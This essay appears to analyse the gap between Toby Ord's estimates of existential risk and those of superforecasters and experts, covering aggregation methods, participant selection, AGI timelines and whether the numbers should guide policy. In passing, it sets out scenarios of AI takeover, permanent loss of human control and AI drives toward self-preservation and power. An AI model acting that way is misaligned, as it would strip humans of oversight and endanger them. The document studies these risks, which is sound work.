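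Taking the mean makes sense for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. If nine people say the risk is negligible and a tenth says 10%, it is then reasonable to treat the risk as about 1%. The median would be negligible however high the tenth person's forecast was. But a few careless answers can badly distort a mean, and participants remembered some people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one predicting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. The median is much less sensitive to such answers. It also did well on the short-run questions, but success on those is poor evidence about how best to combine forecasts of extinction.

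Ord's estimate for nuclear war is therefore close to the superforecasters' median, but a mean for the superforecasters alone might well be several times higher than his estimate. For engineered pandemics, using the mean would probably narrow the gap without closing it. Grilo could not include that risk because the question was not in the main tournament. But if the mean were 15 times the median there too, it would be 0.15%, and Ord's scaled estimate of 2.6% would still be about 17 times as high.

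The institute's confidence intervals don't help choose between the two. For the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk, the upper end of the 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. But the interval reflects how much the median might have changed with a different sample of superforecasters, so it would be just as narrow if they all shared the same mistake.

### Problems with the experts

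The experts' higher estimates also have problems, starting with who took part. The experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup, so many had probably heard and accepted the arguments for worrying about extinction before the tournament began. About half the experts then dropped out. One reader of the institute's announcement argued that joining a months-long debate about the end of the world is a stranger choice for a working scientist than for a superforecaster, who already spends a lot of time forecasting. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The reader suggested testing this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

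This kind of selection could easily have raised the experts' estimates for AI and pandemics. Another reader pointed out that it explains the nuclear war estimate less well, because people in effective altruism tend to consider extinction from nuclear war unlikely. Ord, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, put the risk at 0.1%, while the nuclear experts put it at 0.55%.

Another reason for doubt is that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, though few people are experts in all three. Karger suggested to Rodriguez that the pattern may come from a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, the experts' estimates partly reflect that belief rather than their expertise, and the superforecasters' low estimates may partly reflect a general belief that the world is resilient.

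In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that four months of discussion changed so few minds because participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, rather than methodically updating their beliefs. They think people felt freer to do this when the answer would come too late to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

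The evidence fits that explanation, but part of it also fits a more innocent one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. Superforecasters also faced no embarrassment for wrong forecasts about 2100, so the lack of feedback could have made them complacent as easily as it made others alarmist. The finding is also about people worried about AI, so it is little evidence of whether the biorisk experts were exaggerating.

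Some participants blamed the format. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether dividing people into teams of experts and superforecasters had made both sides more stubborn. But better conditions might not have changed much. Karger said that in a later project on AI risk, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

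## Does the gap give a reason to discount high estimates of AI risk?

In 2026 some AI researchers were giving estimates at least as high as Ord's. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a remark that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes sceptically. Another well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and permanent loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The pandemic forecasts seem to offer a quick way of cutting such figures down:

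1. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is hundreds of times the superforecasters'.
2. The superforecasters are better judges of these risks than he is.
3. His excess comes from a general habit of overestimating risks to humanity.
4. So we should cut his 1 in 10 for AI, and other people's similar estimates, by a large factor.

### Versions of the argument

Thorstad's essay on Ord's pandemic estimate is the thirteenth part of a series called *Exaggerating the Risks*, so he evidently sees the estimate as part of a pattern. His argument doesn't depend on superforecasters. If he is right, Ord based his number on worrying facts about biology that were not enough to support it. Ord may well have done the same for AI, where there was even less evidence.

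James Fodor, another critic of *The Precipice*, broke each catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities. For pandemics, he gave a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible, 10% that it becomes feasible to make one within a century, and 20% that someone makes and releases it. He then gave 10% to governments failing to contain it and 10% to medicine failing too, for a total of 2 in a million. For AI, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century. He put the chance at 10% for each of three further steps: that the AI gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it then wipes humanity out or keeps control for good. That comes to 0.05%. (Hadshar lists it as 0.0005%, apparently because someone read the decimal 0.0005 as a percentage.)

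Fodor doubts that intelligence alone brings power. He argues that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation but rose by taking over existing institutions and winning followers, which a machine without a body might find hard. He also thinks Ord assumes too readily that an advanced AI would maximise a fixed reward. But Fodor says his numbers are mostly illustrative, and they are very sensitive to his choices. Raising the probability of each of the last three AI steps from 10% to 30% would give 1.35%, 27 times his estimate. He also divides Ord's pandemic estimate by about 17,000 and the AI estimate by 200, so even a critic who thinks Ord exaggerates both risks does not discount them equally.

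Other people rely mainly on the superforecasters' reputation. One reader of the tournament results wrote that Tetlock had already shown that superforecasters predict much better than domain experts, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk. Another replied that the best-known comparison was unfair because the researchers combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. On the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields showed no clear difference in accuracy. Some skilled forecasters also give high estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, though a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

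### From pandemics to AI

The argument from reputation also has a logical problem, because the superforecasters forecast AI risk too. Anyone who trusts them over Ord can use their 0.38% estimate instead of deriving a discount from the pandemic gap, and anyone who doesn't has no reason to treat that gap as Ord's mistake. The gap gives a further reason to discount high estimates of AI risk only if there is separate evidence that Ord was wrong about pandemics, which Thorstad and Fodor try to supply.

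The best evidence for a general habit of giving high or low estimates is the correlation between participants' estimates for different risks, but we would see the same correlation whether the worried participants were too worried or the unworried ones too complacent. Ord also fits the pattern badly. If he thought the world was fragile in general, we would expect him to give a high estimate for nuclear war too, but his is close to the superforecasters' and well below the nuclear experts'.

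A defender of the discount could answer that nuclear war is the wrong comparison. When evidence is thin, Ord averages over a wide range of possible values, so perhaps his figures come out too high for new risks and about right for familiar ones. AI belongs with the new risks. This is a fair reply, and it means that Ord's nuclear estimate cannot vindicate his AI estimate. It doesn't tell us how large the discount should be, though, and the available comparisons give wildly different answers:

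| Comparison used to set the discount | Ord ÷ other forecast | Ord's 10% for AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, superforecasters | 330 | 0.03% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 1.4 | 7% |
| Pandemics, biorisk experts | 3.3 | 3% |
| Nuclear war, nuclear experts | 0.18 | 55% |

*Calculated from published estimates, without adjusting for dates or definitions.*

The pandemic discount in the first row would push Ord's AI estimate to less than a tenth of the superforecasters' own, so people who defer to the superforecasters would have to reject the result. The method in the last row is an absurd way to estimate AI risk, but it follows from the same rule. Dividing Ord's AI estimate by the geometric mean of the two superforecaster ratios, about 21, gives 0.47%, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. That is probably luck, because two ratios that differ by a factor of nearly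 250 are little help in estimating a third.

The disagreements about pandemics and AI also arise at different steps. For engineered pandemics, the superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 80 disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction, while the biorisk experts' figures imply one in three. For AI, the superforecasters and the AI experts are much closer on that step. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the AI experts gave 12%. Dividing their extinction estimates by these figures gives about one in six for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. They disagree mainly about whether AI would cause a disaster on that scale. So even if Ord exaggerated the chance that a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction, that would be a different mistake from exaggerating the chance of an AI disaster.

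Definitions probably also matter more for AI than for pandemics. Ord counts a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines as an existential catastrophe, and the tournament's extinction question did not include it. Many AI scenarios would end humanity's prospects while leaving most people alive, which is hard to imagine a pandemic doing. Nobody asked the superforecasters about those scenarios, so part of the gap on AI may not be a disagreement.

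### Timelines and danger

Superforecasters gave low probabilities to several AI results that soon happened, so they might share Ord's view if they understood how fast AI was advancing. A survey after the tournament partly tested this possibility by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

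| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

*Median forecasts from people who answered the later survey, which is why the first row is lower than the tournament's main results.*

When asked to assume early AGI, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, but the experts also tripled theirs, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from nine. The superforecasters' 1% was also still far below Ord's 10%, even though Ord's figure allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. The effect of assuming AGI may be even smaller than it looks, because the conditional question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. Some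 of the 1% could therefore come from other dangers.

Timelines can matter little to someone who doubts the danger. For example, if Fodor were certain that human-level AI would arrive this century, his estimate would only double, from 0.05% to 0.1%.

Superforecasters now seem to expect AGI earlier than they used to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's expert panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, superforecasters expect it around 2047, three years earlier than the experts do. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do.

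Taken at face value, those answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. There is no directly comparable date from 2022, but the two earlier estimates, 0.225% and 1%, are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 was no more than about 23%, or somewhat higher if part of the 1% had other causes. The change looks large, though the comparison is loose because the definitions and the people differ and medians don't combine neatly.

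The panel's superforecasters also now rate AI's importance more highly. The institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase. They may still be underestimating AI's progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that reliability.

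The later project on AI risk that Karger described shows more directly that faster timelines would not necessarily bring agreement about extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Yet after eight weeks the sceptics put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried experts put it at 20%. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of that gap means little, and the near agreement on when powerful AI will arrive is more informative.

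The two groups did disagree about what happens after that. The worried experts gave a median date of 2045 for AI having as much power over humans as humans have over other species, while the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached new continents. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

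The tournament teams had similar arguments. Some participants thought that killing everyone would be very difficult logistically, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others answered that it might not need to hunt anyone, because it could use up resources people need or cool the planet to suit its computers. They also pointed out that humanity would have to prevent every attempt, since one success might be enough.

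AI experts, like forecasters, disagree about the nature of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of opinion. One cluster saw future AI as a tool without goals that we can always switch off, and the other expected it to develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The experts were also split on timelines, with 42% agreeing that AGI was too far away to worry about. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Field thinks better communication would help, but this pattern may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about 10% of those he contacted replied, so the clusters are more informative than the percentages.

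### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

A larger and more recent panel of experts gives lower figures than the tournament's AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe before the end of 2030, and a 2% chance of causing one by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave 0.35% and 5%, and the superforecasters 0.01% and 0.73%. Experts have not necessarily become less worried, because the panel draws on a broader set of scientists, economists and people in industry, whereas many of the tournament's experts joined through an interest in existential risk.

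The panel's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI develops. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, with AI still an assistant to human workers in 2030. The figure rose to 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dying, so a 10% chance of one is a much weaker forecast than a 10% chance of extinction.

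The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters'. It gives both for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put that at 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. As with pandemics, the superforecasters' estimates fall below the experts' for disasters on a global scale, but not generally for smaller accidents and attacks.

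Some recent headlines about catastrophe refer to events much smaller than the tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A million deaths would count as a catastrophe, as would $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy.

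### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the exercise more thoroughly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable model, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of AI and the institutions that govern it. The third is personal judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

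Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't help here, because it is such weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that someone who never gives a probability below 1% is worse than someone who always gives the true probability.

The same problem applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions carries over to other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute has started publishing catastrophe forecasts from a group of AI models. Producing these forecasts is faster and cheaper than running a tournament, but nobody can check them against past extinctions either.

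If this objection succeeds, it undermines both the superforecasters' 0.38% and Ord's 10%, along with any discount based on comparing them. Narayanan and Kapoor would still choose the superforecasters' figures if they had to use any, though they suspect that even these are far too high. They argue that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate can be a sign of loyalty to the AI safety community. They also suspect forecasters of bias because forecasting has links with effective altruism. The argument is plausible for some experts but weaker for the tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup.

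Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out of their analysis the reasons why estimates might be too low. They say that high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who give them. That is a reasonable principle for deciding when governments may coerce people, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. One reader replied that uncertainty means the risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know this if such forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but the reader thought these policies should also work if the risk turned out to be high.

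Governments also can't avoid estimating the risk. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that people in policy debates about AI often assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. He thinks that even if the superforecasters and experts are both wrong, published probabilities at least give people a starting point for explaining why they are more or less worried. This is a good reason to publish the forecasts and be open about how people made them, but a weaker reason to let a particular figure decide a policy.

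AI risk would still be important even after a large discount. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance still means about 30 million. The difference matters a great deal for measures that require large sacrifices, such as stopping AI development, and much less for measures that require small ones. Some of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues considered even their own figures worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

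Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and the largest share of 100 new researchers. This is consistent with the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk, since they still rated AI the largest of the extinction risks they were asked about. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI was more underfunded at the time.
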